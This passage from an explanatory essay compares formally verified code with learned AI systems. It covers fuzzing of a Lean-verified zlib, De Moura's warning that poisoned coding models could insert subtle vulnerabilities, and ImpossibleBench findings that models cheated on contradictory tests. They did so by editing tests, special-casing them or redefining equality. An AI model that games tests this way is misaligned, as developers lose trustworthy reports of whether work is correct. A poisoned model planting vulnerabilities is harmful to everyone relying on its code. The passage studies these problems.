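A deployed program of this kind is conventional software and can have conventional flaws. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on the new zlib. Claude ran the attack over a weekend on a copy without the theorems, so that nothing in the code would reveal that it came with proofs. Sixteen programs fed the copy malformed files for about 19 hours, over 105 million runs in total. They found no memory errors in the application code, but found two bugs elsewhere.

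One was in the unverified code that unpacks ZIP archives. The program read a file's size from the archive and reserved that much memory without checking that the size was plausible. A 156-byte archive could list a file size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) and crash the program.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. A 64-bit computer counts only up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 and then starts again from zero, so if n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and could then write far more data than would fit.

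Programmers can fix both bugs by checking the size first. This works for every file with a false size, including files no attacker has written yet. Nobody has found such a fix for adversarial images or for KataGo's trouble with rings.

Attackers can still target the AI that writes the code. De Moura warns that someone who poisoned a coding model's training data could make it add subtle vulnerabilities to everything it writes. Requiring a proof catches vulnerabilities that violate the specification, but not those it doesn't cover. For example, encryption code might give the right answer every time but take slightly longer for some secret keys, which could help an attacker work out the key. A proof that the output is correct would not reveal this. Someone would also have to specify and prove that the running time does not depend on the key.

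### When the check is only a set of tests

Most AI-written software has no proof of correctness, and developers rely on tests instead. A test gives a few inputs and their expected outputs, so it specifies the task only partly, and a model can pass it without doing the task.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models do this. They took existing programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. In one version they altered a single expected answer, and in another they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models not to modify the tests, and to stop and report any that were wrong. No solution that followed the instructions could pass, so every pass was cheating.

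On tasks based on bugs in real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one test expected a wrong answer and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems where one test expected a wrong answer, it cheated only 2.9% of the time. Sometimes models edited the tests. In other cases they wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer, counted how often the test had called a function, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

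On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest instructions and 1% under the strictest. On the larger tasks, letting models stop and flag a task for human attention lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%, but helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but the models then solved fewer of the original tasks, which could be solved without cheating. Other language models used to detect cheating caught 86% to 89% of it on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger ones.

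These were 2025 models, and current ones may cheat more or less often. Even when a model doesn't cheat, many of the programs that pass the tests can be wrong if it rarely writes a right one. Suppose that 1% of a model's programs are right, and that the tests pass all of these and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 programs, the tests pass 100 right ones and 99 wrong ones, so almost half of the accepted programs are wrong. If developers also train the model to pass tests, it may learn to produce more of the wrong programs that pass.

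A formal proof removes this problem only for the properties somebody has specified. A model rewarded for proving the zlib equation could still earn the full reward by writing a program that never compresses anything.

### Karpathy on what people can verify

In November 2025 Karpathy distinguished tasks that people can specify, which suit conventional programming, from tasks whose results they can verify, which suit machine learning. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he writes that to practise a task, a model must be able to start again after each attempt, make many attempts, and have each one scored automatically.

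OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* describes an early system that searched for proofs in the formal language Lean and trained on each one it found. After eight rounds of search and training, it solved 41.2% of a standard set of competition problems, compared with 29.3% for the previous best system. Because Lean checked every proof, the system could train on its own proofs without learning from invalid ones.

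Karpathy's conditions help predict which skills a model can acquire, but not whether its answers will be safe to rely on. Go meets all three conditions, yet KataGo loses to an attacker that a beginner can beat. A program can verify who won a finished game, which is enough for training, but it cannot verify that a particular move is correct. When the answer is a Lean proof, a program can check the answer itself exactly before anyone uses it.

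Spam filtering, image recognition and open-ended requests have no such check, because no specification defines the correct output. Users can report spam only after the filter has let it through, and labels on a million photographs do not include the right label for the next one. CaMeL's policy code can control who receives a letter, but it cannot check the letter's quality.

### Will verified code replace learned systems?

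If AI can write and verify conventional software cheaply, fewer tasks might need a learned system at run time. De Moura expects developers to rebuild the most important software, such as cryptography, databases and compilers, with proofs of correctness. This could make computers much more secure, but the rebuilt software would replace few learned systems, because conventional software already does nearly all of these jobs.

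The claim is more convincing for tasks where the only obstacle was the work of writing the code. An office that has an agent read the same kind of spreadsheet every week could instead have the agent write a program once. The program would follow fixed steps, so text hidden in a spreadsheet could not give it new instructions.

De Moura also suggests a shortcut for writing specifications, which is to use a slow program that is obviously correct. An AI can then write a fast version and prove that the two always give the same result. This could produce fast conventional code for many tasks where the simple method is too slow. It does not help with Go, where the slow program is exhaustive search, because nobody knows a fast program that always finds a correct move.

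This approach helps even less with faces or spam. Claude could write a million lines of rules for recognising faces, but the kernel would have no theorem to check. Developers would have to test the rules on labelled photographs, as they test a neural network, and would get the same average-case guarantee.

People are giving language models work that no software did before, such as answering email and booking travel. So even if verified code takes over many well-specified tasks, the number of tasks that depend on a learned system at run time may still grow.
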